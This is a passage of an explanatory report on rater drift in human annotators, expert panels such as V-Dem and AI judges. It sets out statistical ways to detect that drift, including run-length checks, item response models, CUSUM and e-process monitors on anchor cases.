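A run is a sequence of identical labels that an annotator gave one after another. The mean run length rose from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in Batches 6 and 7. The rise was clearest for two of the three annotators, who also produced more runs of five or longer. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these two were labelling on autopilot.

But run length also depends on how common each label is. If the tweets come in random order and the annotator judges each one separately, the expected mean run length in a long sequence is

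1 / (1 − Σₖ f(k)²)

where f(k) is the share of the annotator's labels in category k. With three equally common labels, this is 1.5. With shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, it is 1.83. A batch with fewer positive tweets could therefore account for most of the rise even if the annotators were paying full attention. The final labels in the dataset, about 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, give 1.62.

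A better check is to shuffle each annotator's labels within a batch many times and compare the original mean run length with the shuffled values. Shuffling keeps the label shares but removes the order, so only an excess over the shuffled values suggests that one label influenced the next. Even then, the cause could be innocent, such as several tweets about the same event appearing together. The paper proposes an alert when the mean run length exceeds 1.8, but that threshold would not suit other tasks. For example, an attentive annotator who marks 14% of chatbot replies as violations would have an expected mean run length of about 4.2.

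The annotators also became faster, with the median time between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by Batch 6. However, the largest gain in speed came between Batches 1 and 2, when kappa was stable, and speed had levelled off before kappa dropped sharply in Batch 5. This is some evidence against the autopilot explanation, since people who stop deliberating would normally speed up. The times were also nearly the same for tweets on which the annotators agreed and those on which they disagreed, but this comparison is less informative. Correct labels on easy tweets and careless labels are both quick, so the two effects could cancel.

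Longer tweets were only slightly harder, with kappa falling from 0.77 for the shortest group to 0.73 for the longest. Kappa was 0.757 both for tweets that a language classifier identified as Setswana and for those it identified as another language, usually the closely related Northern Sotho. The paper concludes that harder tweets did not cause the decline. But it attributes the confusion between "negative" and "neutral" to indirect and ironic political comment, which neither tweet length nor the classifier's output captures. It also doesn't say that tweets were assigned to batches at random, so later batches could have contained more such comment.

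### Does a time gap cause disagreement?

The annotators worked on their own schedules, so one annotator might label a tweet weeks after another did. Agreement was much higher when all three labelled a tweet at nearly the same time. The last column below shows the share of annotator pairs who agreed, calculated from kappa using the five categories.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Pairs that agree |
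|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues call this time gap the dominant predictor of agreement. They recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in live online sessions.

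The time gap, the batch and the academic calendar all changed together. The average gap was under a day in Batches 1 and 2 and over 20 days in Batch 7. Batches 1 to 3 took place during a period of ordinary lectures, Batch 5 coincided with tests and deadlines, and Batch 7 lasted a month and extended into preparation for the end of the semester. The paper suggests that academic pressure made the students spread out their work, and that the longer gaps reduced agreement. But the same pressure could also have reduced agreement by making the students less careful, regardless of the gaps.

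Differences between batches can't explain all of the pattern. If the gap made no difference within a batch, kappa for the tweets labelled within a minute would be a weighted average of the batches' kappas, so it could not exceed the highest of them. Kappa was 0.92 in Batch 1 and similar in Batch 2, and the 65 training tweets are too few to raise the average much. Agreement on the tweets labelled within a minute must therefore have been higher than on other tweets from the same batches. The four gap categories can't explain all of the pattern either, because kappa in Batch 7 was 0.60, lower than the average for tweets labelled more than a day apart. Agreement may have kept falling as the gaps grew from days to weeks, or something else may also have been reducing it.

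The drop in kappa from 0.98 to 0.80 is hard to attribute to drift. Kappa falls as soon as the gap between labels exceeds a minute, then stays the same for gaps of up to an hour and up to a day. An annotator's standard is unlikely to change that much in a few minutes. In 901 cases, three people labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other, so they were probably working through the list together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. If the line between "negative" and "neutral" is as ambiguous as the paper says, 98% agreement would be surprising among three people judging independently.

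If the annotators did confer, the 0.98 figure does not measure independent agreement, and part of the decline across batches occurred because the joint sessions ended, not because labelling got worse. Live sessions would then raise kappa without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Comparing labels made at different times can reveal a drift that all annotators share, which agreement between people who label on the same day can't show. If one person labels a tweet in March and another labels it in May, the change in their shared standard appears as a disagreement between them.

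The timestamps can show whether this happened. Suppose annotators A and B disagree about 100 tweets, with one choosing "negative" and the other "neutral". B labelled 50 of them after A and the other 50 before A. If B simply chooses "negative" more readily than A, B's label might be the negative one for 35 tweets in each half. The later label would then be "negative" for 35 tweets in the first half and 15 in the second, or 50 out of 100. If both annotators are becoming readier to choose "negative", the later label might instead be the negative one for 35 tweets in each half, or 70 out of 100. The test fails if the same person always labels last, because the effect of labelling later then can't be separated from the difference between the annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they have released the timestamps it needs.

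Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch, with the tweets in random order, would also help because it holds the calendar period and the mix of tweets roughly constant. Another useful comparison would use anchors mixed at random into every batch.

| Explanation for falling agreement | Short and long gaps within a batch | Anchors mixed into every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators stopped working together | Agreement high only when they work at the same time | Agreement falls when joint sessions end |
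| Standards changed over time | Agreement falls gradually as the gap grows | Labels shift in a consistent direction |
| Annotators became careless | Little difference | Agreement falls, with errors in all directions |
| Later tweets were harder | Little difference | Agreement stays the same |

The within-batch comparison would still be observational, since annotators choose when to work. A team could instead assign the gaps at random, with the annotators labeling half of a batch at the same time but in separate rooms, and the other half a week apart. A difference between the halves could not come from conversation, the tweets or the batch.

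Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest using anchors, with annotators re-labeling a small fixed set of tweets from the training batch at the start of each new batch. This would add little work, but the annotators had already discussed their disagreements on those tweets and might remember the answers. They would also be fresh at the start of a batch, so the anchors would miss any deterioration later on. Unfamiliar tweets scattered through the batch would be better anchors.

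### Finding a batch effect in a log

To find a batch effect, a team first needs to know how much batches differ by chance. If 20% of replies are violations and each batch is a random sample of 500, the label rate will have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points across batches. A batch at 28% between two batches at 20% would be well outside that range. The return to 20% suggests a temporary cause, but the batch could also have contained more violations.

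A staggered schedule can separate these explanations. Suppose A labelled the unusual batch on Monday and B labelled it on Thursday. If both rates rose, the replies were probably different. If only A's rose, the cause is more likely something about A's session. If both had worked on Monday, a shared disturbance would look the same as a change in the replies. The short windows and live sessions recommended for the Setswana campaign would therefore remove useful information. A team that wants both high agreement and a way to detect batch effects could stagger only part of each batch.

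Random order helps in a different way. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between two batches. The researchers point out that drift would affect all groups of papers alike, because the items came in random order. This makes comparisons between groups safer than the absolute rates. The researchers also recalculated their main results within each batch. Most of the other annotator's results held in the first batch alone, but a link between annoyance and the subject "we" appeared only in the second, which pooling the batches would have hidden. That annotator's overall rate was flat only after the first fifth of the items, which suggests a settling-in period.

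### The date of a lesson and the date of its score

Settling in was much more pronounced in a study of classroom teaching. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014) analysed two years of ratings of 458 middle-school teachers, made with a standard observation protocol, to separate changes in teaching from changes in the raters. Raters who score lessons live score each one on the day it is taught, so higher scores in spring could mean either better teaching or more lenient raters.

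Video recordings break this link because raters can score a lesson long after it took place. A varied delay is essential. If raters scored every lesson exactly 100 days later, the two dates would still move together, and a steady rise could belong to either. Suppose instead that raters score a random mixture of autumn and spring lessons in both June and July, with these invented averages:

| | Scored in June | Scored in July |
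|---|---|---|
| Autumn lessons | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Spring lessons | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Spring lessons score 0.1 higher than autumn lessons in both scoring months, so teaching improved slightly. Both sets score 0.4 higher when scored in July than in the other month, so the raters became more lenient, although no rater scored the same lesson twice.

Casabianca and colleagues extended the usual variance model to estimate such trends. In simplified form, if rater r scores lesson i,

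score = μ + c(i) + f(lesson date) + g(scoring date) + h_r(scoring date) + error

Here c(i) stands for stable differences between teachers, classes and lessons. The function f is the trend in average teaching quality, g is the trend in the raters' average severity, and h_r is how far rater r departs from that average over time. The trends are smooth curves, so a rater's severity can change quickly at first and slowly later. Estimating h_r also requires raters to receive comparable lessons or score some of the same ones.

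The trends in teaching quality were small, but the raters drifted a great deal in their first days of scoring and continued to drift for nearly two years. They did not converge on a common level of severity as they gained experience, and the model's estimate of the differences between them grew over the study.

The trends contributed modest variance compared with the raters' overall differences in severity, their errors on particular lessons and the residual error. But a trend that all the raters share can distort a comparison between two periods because, like an AI judge's offset, it does not average out over many lessons.

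A team that labels chatbot replies could use the same design. It could save replies from January to March, shuffle them, and have annotators label them throughout April. Any trend in the labels by reply date would then reflect changes in the chatbot or its users, and any trend by labeling date would reflect changes in the annotators. This delays labeling, so the method is unsuitable for replies that need an immediate check.

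### Hidden answers with expert scores

The classroom model detects changes in the raters' severity, but it can't show whether they scored accurately to begin with. In *What is in a Score?*, White (2025) reanalysed data from the same project, using calibration exercises in which raters scored lessons that already had master scores. Analyses of agreement missed some of the raters' error, and most of it was systematic rather than random. A log without trusted scores would not reveal such errors.

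Some testing companies check raters during routine work by mixing in answers that experts have already scored. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied 1,329 raters who scored short written answers in a US school assessment. The raters were not told which answers experts had already scored. These made up 5% of the answers and produced 644,670 scores for analysis. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error on roughly one answer in seven.

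Average accuracy hardly changed as raters gained experience, with an estimated trend of less than about 0.015 points over 30 days. Individual raters had different trends, and including these improved the model considerably. Evening raters were slightly less accurate, making about one extra one-point error in every 80 answers.

These results don't show that the raters' standard was stable. Palermo measured the absolute difference from the expert score, which ignores direction. If raters at first score 7.5% of answers a point too high and 7.5% a point too low, and later score 15% a point too low, the average absolute difference is 0.15 both times, even though the raters have become stricter. The time variable counted days since a rater first scored a given question, not calendar dates, so a disturbance on one date would affect raters at different points in their timelines and might not appear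 as a trend. The model also fitted a straight line for each rater, so it could miss a rapid change in the first few days like the one in the classroom study.

Accuracy depended much more on which answers were scored than on who scored them. Differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variance in accuracy, compared with about 3% for raters, 3% for questions and 1% for scoring teams. Most of the remaining 71% was unexplained variation in individual scores. A rater's accuracy can therefore differ greatly between two days because one day's answers were harder. A supervisor should adjust for the difficulty of the hidden answers before concluding that the rater has changed.

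An earlier study by Palermo and two colleagues did measure the direction of drift. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by their employer, the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, reports that they compared raters with expert scores in three yearly rounds from 2016 to 2018. Scoring was relatively stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter for short answers in English. For essays, it became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. But drift in opposite directions can cancel in a total, so someone who used the scores for a single essay trait could still see a change that came from the raters.

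## Expert panels whose members change

For some questions, expert scores are the only ones available, so there is no trusted answer to check them against. The largest public example is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that rates political institutions in 182 countries every year. Its experts join and leave, the countries change, and news coverage of threats to democracy has grown. A fall in the ratings could come from any of these changes.

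*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem. About 2,000 took part in the first wave, which covered 1900 to 2012. V-Dem later recruited at least 1,700 more, partly to replace people who had left. It aims for five experts per country on each question, and most of them rate only one country. One question asks how free a country was from political killings in a given year, on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). If a country's average falls from 3.2 to 2.6 after two of its experts are replaced, killings may have increased, or the new experts may be stricter about what counts as "mostly respected".

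### Thresholds and reliability

V-Dem does not simply average the ratings. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe an ordinal item response model, a type of model from educational testing. Each country has a true position z on a continuous scale in a given year, and expert r perceives that position with some error. The expert also has a set of thresholds, τ, that divide the scale into categories. The probability that the expert gives category k is

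Pr(k) = F((τ_{r,k} − z) / σ_r) − F((τ_{r,k−1} − z) / σ_r)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, usually a normal curve, and σ_r is the typical size of this expert's errors. An expert with higher thresholds is more severe, because a country needs a better record to earn the same score. The inverse of σ_r is the expert's discrimination.

Testing organisations often use a simpler relative, the many-facet Rasch model:

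log [Pr(k) / Pr(k − 1)] = z − d_q − λ_r − s_k

Here d_q is the difficulty of question q, λ_r is the severity of rater r, and s_k is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. The standard version gives each rater one severity and assumes all raters discriminate equally well.

That assumption matters for measuring drift because a loss of discrimination can look like a change in severity. Suppose an expert gives the top score to any country they perceive as above 0.5 on the scale, and their perceptions are typically off by 0.5. The table shows how often two countries would receive the top score.

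| Expert | Country at 1 | Country at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (threshold 0.5, errors 0.5) | 84% | 16% |
| More severe (threshold 1.0, errors 0.5) | 50% | 2% |
| Less discriminating (threshold 0.5, errors 2.0) | 60% | 40% |

The more severe expert gives fewer top scores to both the better and the worse country, while the less discriminating expert gives fewer to the better country and more to the worse one. Ratings of only better countries, like the one at 1, are therefore not enough to distinguish the two changes, much as a test with only prime numbers could not show what had changed in GPT-4. Park's thesis on rater drift uses a model that separates severity from discrimination over time.

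### Three experts and no common scale

Item response models can compare experts only if something connects their ratings. Suppose experts A and B judge whether the same elections were fair in round 1, and expert C judges different elections in round 2. For simplicity, assume that all the elections in a round are equally fair and that every expert's errors have a typical size of 1. A says "fair" 50% of the time, and B and C each say it 31% of the time.

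A and B judged the same elections, so B's threshold must be 0.5 higher than A's. If the elections in round 1 are at 0 on the scale, A's threshold is 0 and B's is 0.5. But C's ratings fit all of these explanations equally well:

| Position of elections in round 2 | C's threshold | C's expected share of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.5 (as severe as B) | 31% |
| −0.5 (less fair) | 0 (as severe as A) | 31% |
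| 1 (fairer) | 1.5 (more severe than either) | 31% |

The probabilities depend only on the difference between an election's position and an expert's threshold, so adding the same number to every position and threshold in round 2 leaves all the predictions unchanged. More elections would give a more precise estimate of C's 31% but would not help to choose between the rows.

A shared expert can replace a shared case only if we assume that the expert did not drift. Suppose A also judges the round 2 elections. If A still says "fair" 50% of the time and A's threshold has not moved, the elections are as fair as before and C is as severe as B. If A now says "fair" 31% of the time, either the elections are less fair or A has become more severe.

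### Overlap coding, bridge coding and vignettes

V-Dem uses several devices to connect its experts:

| Device | What experts have in common | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap coding | Different groups of experts rate some of the same years in one country | Historical experts also rate about 20 later years, usually 1900 to 1920 |
| Bridge coding | One expert rates two or more countries over a long period | About 12% of experts, covering 2.5 countries each on average |
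| Lateral coding | One expert rates several countries at a single date | About 350 experts, covering 5.5 countries each on average |
| Anchoring vignettes | Experts from many countries rate the same invented cases | Since 2015–16, now for nearly all expert-rated questions |

Overlap coding revealed a clear difference in standards between historical experts, who mostly rate the nineteenth century, and contemporary experts. The historical experts often gave higher scores for the same years. Pemstein and colleagues think they were comparing those years with a period when most countries were less democratic. The difference is in the same direction as the shift in Levari and colleagues' ethics-review experiment, in which participants became stricter when bad cases became rarer.

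V-Dem adjusts for this with an offset. If contemporary experts give a country an average of 1.8 for 1900 to 1920 and the historical expert gives it 2.4, V-Dem subtracts the 0.6 difference from the historical expert's scores when it calculates the model's starting estimates. A score of 3 for 1850 therefore enters as 2.4. The model then combines this estimate with the expert's actual ratings.

Replacement experts caused a similar problem. Until 2020, most of them rated only the years from 2005 onwards, so they might have judged recent events by recent standards. V-Dem now asks recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Recruits since then have agreed more closely with long-serving experts on the years both groups rated. The extra years may have helped, but better recruitment could also explain the improvement, because V-Dem compared successive groups of recruits and did not assign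 the extra years at random. A company could similarly have new annotators label a wide range of old chatbot replies before they start on new ones.

Bridge coding works only for experts who know more than one country well. Vignettes require no such knowledge, because the description contains everything an expert needs to answer. V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the boundaries between categories. Nearly all experts would give the same score to a country with systematic killings, so their answers would reveal little about where they draw the line. Ratings also provide little information about thresholds if experts disagree about which of two vignettes describes the worse situation. In 2018, V-Dem replaced its worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total.

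Some countries, usually one to three per question, still have no link to the rest of the network. For these, the model relies on prior assumptions that experts on the same country have similar thresholds and that average thresholds are similar across countries. In the three-expert example, assuming that C is as severe as the average of A and B would put C's threshold at 0.25 and the round 2 elections at −0.25. The model would then estimate that elections had become less fair, but this conclusion would come from the assumption about C.

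When a panel loses experts, the model's prior can also make a country appear to change. Pemstein and colleagues fitted a version of the model whose prior pulled every country towards the middle of the scale. Its estimate of the Netherlands' freedom from political killings fell in 2013 and 2014, even though this was the only period in which all the raters agreed that there were none. The prior had more influence in those years because fewer experts rated them. V-Dem now centres the prior on each country's own average rating, which removed the false decline but leaves an isolated group's shared leniency or severity largely uncorrected.

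### Did the world change or did the experts?

Little and Meng argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that changing standards may explain some of the recent fall in democracy ratings. Average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that also uses expert judgement, declined modestly in the decade to 2021. The paper compares these scores with indicators that require less judgement, such as the winner's share of the vote, whether the ruling party lost the last election, and whether the constitution limits the leader's term.

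They found little evidence of global decline in these indicators. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Leaders who had reached their term limits tried to evade them in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend. In 2020, an index that averaged 12 indicators was close to its highest level. The number of journalists in prison was one exception, having risen since the early 2000s, although the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. The index included neither figure.

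Little and Meng also give a simple model of how experts could create a false decline:

change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

The shared bias could grow because experts see more reports of undemocratic behaviour or because they judge the same behaviour more harshly. V-Dem's thresholds differ between experts but do not change over time, so either effect would appear in the model's estimates as a change in the countries.

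Their comparison uses the objective indicators as an anchor, so it works only if the relationship between those indicators and democracy stays constant. Leaders could weaken that relationship by banning fewer parties and putting more pressure on courts or the media. Little and Meng reply that leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more elections. But they acknowledge that leaders might also have governed worse and used manipulation to offset the votes they lost. Leaders would then lose elections at the same rate while democracy declined.

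Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defend the V-Dem ratings, which several of them help to produce. They show that the objective index can be badly wrong about individual countries. China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because only four of the 12 indicators had data for it, and it met the low standard for each. Turkey's highest score was for 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng meant the index to summarise global trends and advise against using it for single countries, but errors this large make it a poor anchor for global trends too.

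More than 40% of the country-years in the index lacked at least a quarter of the indicators, and data were missing more often where V-Dem recorded a decline. Knutsen and colleagues therefore conclude that the indicators are biased against finding backsliding. But this argument is partly circular, because it uses V-Dem's disputed ratings to identify the countries that became less democratic.

### Looking for a shift in V-Dem's own ratings

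Knutsen and colleagues also used the V-Dem data to test whether experts had grown more pessimistic. If all of them had, scores should have fallen fairly evenly. But between 2012 and 2022, the index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11, with no clear change in more than 100. Ratings of free expression and censorship fell more often than ratings of elections.

This pattern rules out a shift that lowered every score equally. It is weaker evidence against a shared change in thresholds, which would affect borderline countries most. Suppose every expert's errors have a typical size of 0.5 and the threshold for the top score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A country at 2 on the scale would still receive the top score 99% of the time, but a country at 0.6 would receive it 34% of the time instead of 58%. The declines were more common among countries with intermediate scores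 than among the most democratic quarter. Real backsliding could also produce this difference, and a shift in standards does not explain why some countries' scores rose.

Another test used experts' revisions to their past scores. V-Dem experts can change their earlier ratings when they add a new year, so those who had become more pessimistic might have lowered their old scores. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of 23 indicators. Less than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores on any indicator, and the changes were not consistently pessimistic.

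This makes it unlikely that experts were revising their earlier ratings to fit a gloomier view, but they may still have judged new years by different standards. The coding interface displays their earlier ratings, and changing one takes effort, so an expert could leave a 3 in place for 2015 and give a 2 to identical conditions in 2022. Asking experts to rate 2015 again without seeing their previous answer would be a stronger test.

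Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether one-year changes in countries' scores had become more alike, as a shared bias might cause, and found that they had not. This result is little evidence for or against the simple additive bias they set out to test, because adding the same amount to every country's change would not alter the spread of the changes. Such a bias would affect the average yearly changes, which were tiny. Even so, a fall of half a point a year on a 100-point scale would amount to five points in a decade.

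The measurement model gives some protection if only a few experts become more pessimistic, because it compares their ratings with those of the country's other experts and gives less weight to experts who seem unreliable. V-Dem also checks each expert's newest ratings against a prediction based on their past behaviour and the other experts' new ratings. Neither safeguard would work if all of a country's experts became stricter in the same years, and Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably could not correct for this.

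### Surveys and an experiment on pessimism

Changes in who takes part could also lower the ratings, for example if pessimists are more willing to volunteer. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues examined this in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, using data from Bright Line Watch, a group that has repeatedly surveyed American political scientists since 2017. It invites about 10,000 people to each survey, and 500 to 1,000 usually respond.

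People who had answered many of the surveys rated American democracy about the same as people who had answered only one or two. In October 2022, the average rating out of 100 was 65 among political scientists who did not use Twitter, 68 among those who used it without regularly posting about American democracy, and 66 among those who posted about American democracy at least weekly. These results are evidence against the idea that the most engaged experts give the lowest ratings.

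The researchers also asked 544 respondents about their involvement with V-Dem. The 60 whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of 13 countries higher on average than the rest did, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. Respondents who had taken part or would be willing to do so rated all 13 countries higher than the others did, and four of those differences were significant. V-Dem therefore does not seem to attract unusually pessimistic political scientists, at least in the United States. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House's reply to Little and Meng, points out that most Freedom House analysts live outside the United States, so American news alone is unlikely to have shifted their standards.

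These comparisons are between people surveyed at the same time, so they can rule out some effects of selection and turnover but, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, not a change that affected everyone. Their comparison with the general public comes closer to a test of drift. Experts rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did from 2017 to 2022, and the gap was largest in 2023. So experts had not become more pessimistic than the public, but both groups may have followed the same news.

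*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the proposed mechanism with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024. A random half answered a question about global trends in democracy before questions about their own country, and the other half answered in the opposite order. If global pessimism affects judgements of individual countries, thinking about the world first should have made the experts more negative about their own country.

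| Trend in the expert's own country (0 = large decline, 1 = large improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The restaurant question checked for a general change in mood. Experts who had just thought about global democracy were more negative about restaurants, but the effect on their view of democracy was not significant. Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts can separate global from local trends on their own subject. The interval for the democracy effect is too wide to establish that, because it includes an effect of 11% of the scale. The experiment also changed only the order of the questions, and 88% of the experts already believed that democracy had declined worldwide, so a reminder would probably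 have much less effect than years of alarming news.

The researchers then examined how the same experts had rated their countries from 2012 to 2023. For the variables in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, experts with the most positive view of their country's trend recorded changes higher by 16% of the rating scale than experts with the most negative view. For views of the global trend, the difference was 9%. This suggests that experts rely more on local knowledge than on global impressions, but the survey came after the ratings, so it cannot show whether these views influenced them.

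The analysis also adjusted for differences between countries, so it effectively compared experts who rated the same country. If all of Hungary's experts had become stricter by the same amount, the adjustment would have removed the shift. The analysis therefore cannot rule out the shared bias that Little and Meng describe.

The studies make some explanations for the fall in ratings less likely, including the recruitment of pessimists and large revisions of old scores, but they do not settle whether the experts' common standard moved. Little and Meng mention a model by Christopher Fariss that allows standards to change over time, which he applied to reports of human rights abuses. To detect such a change, the model needs some variables whose standards stayed constant, so researchers who disagree about the common standard would then disagree about which variables those are.

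### Conditions for separating turnover from drift

A labelling team can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning its links in advance. What it can learn depends on what the rounds have in common:

| In common between rounds | What the team can estimate | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Differences between annotators within each round | Whether the cases or the standards changed |
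| Some annotators | How newcomers compare with returning annotators | Whether the cases changed or the returning annotators drifted |
| Some cases | The change in the pool's standard | Whether turnover or drift caused it |
| Some annotators and some cases | Drift in returning annotators, and the severity of leavers and newcomers | Whether memory or a batch effect influenced the results |

The estimates in the last row require returning annotators to label some of the common cases in both rounds, without seeing their earlier answers, and leavers and newcomers to label common cases too. The model needs a separate set of thresholds for each annotator in each round, and enough labels to estimate them. If each person labels only a few common cases, the team may have to assume that annotators' thresholds are similar, as V-Dem does, and the results will partly reflect that assumption.

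A common case must also look the same to annotators in both rounds. An expert who rates the year 1975 today may know about killings that nobody had documented when the first experts rated it. A lower rating would then come from better information, not a stricter standard. Vignettes avoid this problem because the description stays the same. If experts who rated a vignette in 2016 gave it a lower score in 2026, their thresholds would probably have risen.

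But a stable rating for a vignette would not settle the V-Dem dispute. In Little and Meng's model, the bias can enter through the information experts receive about a country. If news coverage of abuses becomes heavier, an expert might overestimate their number in a real country while still applying the same standard to an invented case. Repeated vignettes can therefore detect a change in how experts convert evidence into scores, but not in how they gather it.

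This is less of a problem for chatbot replies, since the annotator can usually read the whole reply. A team's anchors should include some replies near the boundary of the principle, to estimate severity, and some clear cases, to estimate discrimination. If separate groups handle medical and legal replies, a few annotators should label both, as V-Dem's bridge coders do for countries. Otherwise a difference between the medical and legal violation rates could come from the groups' different standards.

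Researchers, including Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) and Choi and colleagues (2026), have begun to apply item response models to labels for AI evaluation. If a provider has withdrawn every judge on a panel and the team kept no record of those judges' labels on common cases, the new judges are in the same position as expert C.

The statistical models described here also place all cases on a single scale, which may be too simple for AI judges. Two versions of a judge can disagree consistently about which cases are worse, as Zhang and Yang found with Gemma. A statistical model with only thresholds and discrimination would tend to treat such disagreement as random error, so a team should also compare the disagreement between versions with each version's test-retest floor.

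## Sequential tests on a judge in service

A team that knows when its judge will change can compare the two versions on frozen cases before switching. With a hosted model, the team may never hear about the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and looked for shifts in the probabilities they gave to a single next token. It detected about 2.2 changes per model per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.9 at Nebius. Such a change may not affect a judge's labels, and the probabilities for one token can't show whether it did. To find out, a team has to keep re-scoring anchors while the judge is in use and test the results as they arrive.

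### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

McNemar's test and the paired t-test control false alarms for one planned comparison. If a team tests after every new label and stops at the first significant result, each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests on accumulating data overlap, so the increase is smaller. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten such tests raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. A threshold of 1.07% for each test brings the overall rate back to 5%.

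That correction works only if the team fixes the number of tests in advance, but a monitor keeps testing indefinitely. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that someone who stops the first time p falls below the threshold is certain to get a false alarm eventually. By 10,000 observations, the false-alarm rate can be more than double the intended rate. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an older name for this practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

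A rolling z-test has the same problem. It takes the latest w anchors, averages the gap between the judge's score and the human label, and compares this average with a baseline:

z = (average gap in the window − baseline gap) / (s / √w)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gaps. The monitor raises an alarm when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and repeats the test each time an anchor enters the window. With windows of 50 anchors, 1,000 anchors contain 20 non-overlapping windows. Even testing only those 20 would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing the overlapping windows adds to that.

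### Running totals

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954, was designed for continuous monitoring. In a simple version for detecting greater leniency, the running total after n anchors is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

where xₙ is the amount by which the latest gap exceeds the baseline and k is a small allowance. While the judge stays the same, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Suppose k is 0.02 and the team sets the alarm at 5. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total rises by 0.05 per anchor on average and reaches 5 after about 100 anchors.

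The Page-Hinkley test lets its total fall below zero and raises an alarm when the total has climbed far enough above its lowest point. With a fixed baseline, this is equivalent to CUSUM. Many versions instead use the running average of the data as the baseline, so a slow change gradually shifts the baseline too.

The usual measure of false alarms for these methods is the average run length. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25, the CUSUM above has an average run length of roughly 2,000 anchors. That figure depends on the amount of noise, so the team has to know how its judge's scores normally vary before it can choose a threshold.

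An alarm threshold tuned on one judge model may not suit the next. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules for long dialogues on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 changes with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected more changes, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change.

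### Evidence that multiplies

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a team may check at any time without increasing the false-alarm rate. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and, before each anchor, bets some of it that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 under any betting strategy. A large gain is therefore evidence that the judge has changed.

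The chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 in a fair game is at most 1%. If it were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at 100 would have an expected wealth above 1, which a fair game rules out. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds no matter how long the monitor runs or how many times someone inspects it.

### Anchors, incoming cases and a guard window

Li uses e-processes to decide whether a fall in scores comes from the judge or from the incoming cases. The method runs two monitors at once.

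In the main monitor, a cheap AI judge scores every incoming case and a stronger judge scores a random sample, 30% in the main experiments. The monitor uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's, and accumulates evidence that quality has fallen separately for each combination of rubric and topic. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

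The anchor monitor watches the strong judge. After every fifth case, the current version re-scores one randomly chosen anchor with a frozen human label. If y is the judge's score and h the human label, both from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

which also lies between 0 and 1. The baseline g₀ is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set. Each re-scored anchor then produces two e-values per rubric:

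e (more lenient) = 1 + λ(g − g₀)

e (stricter) = 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

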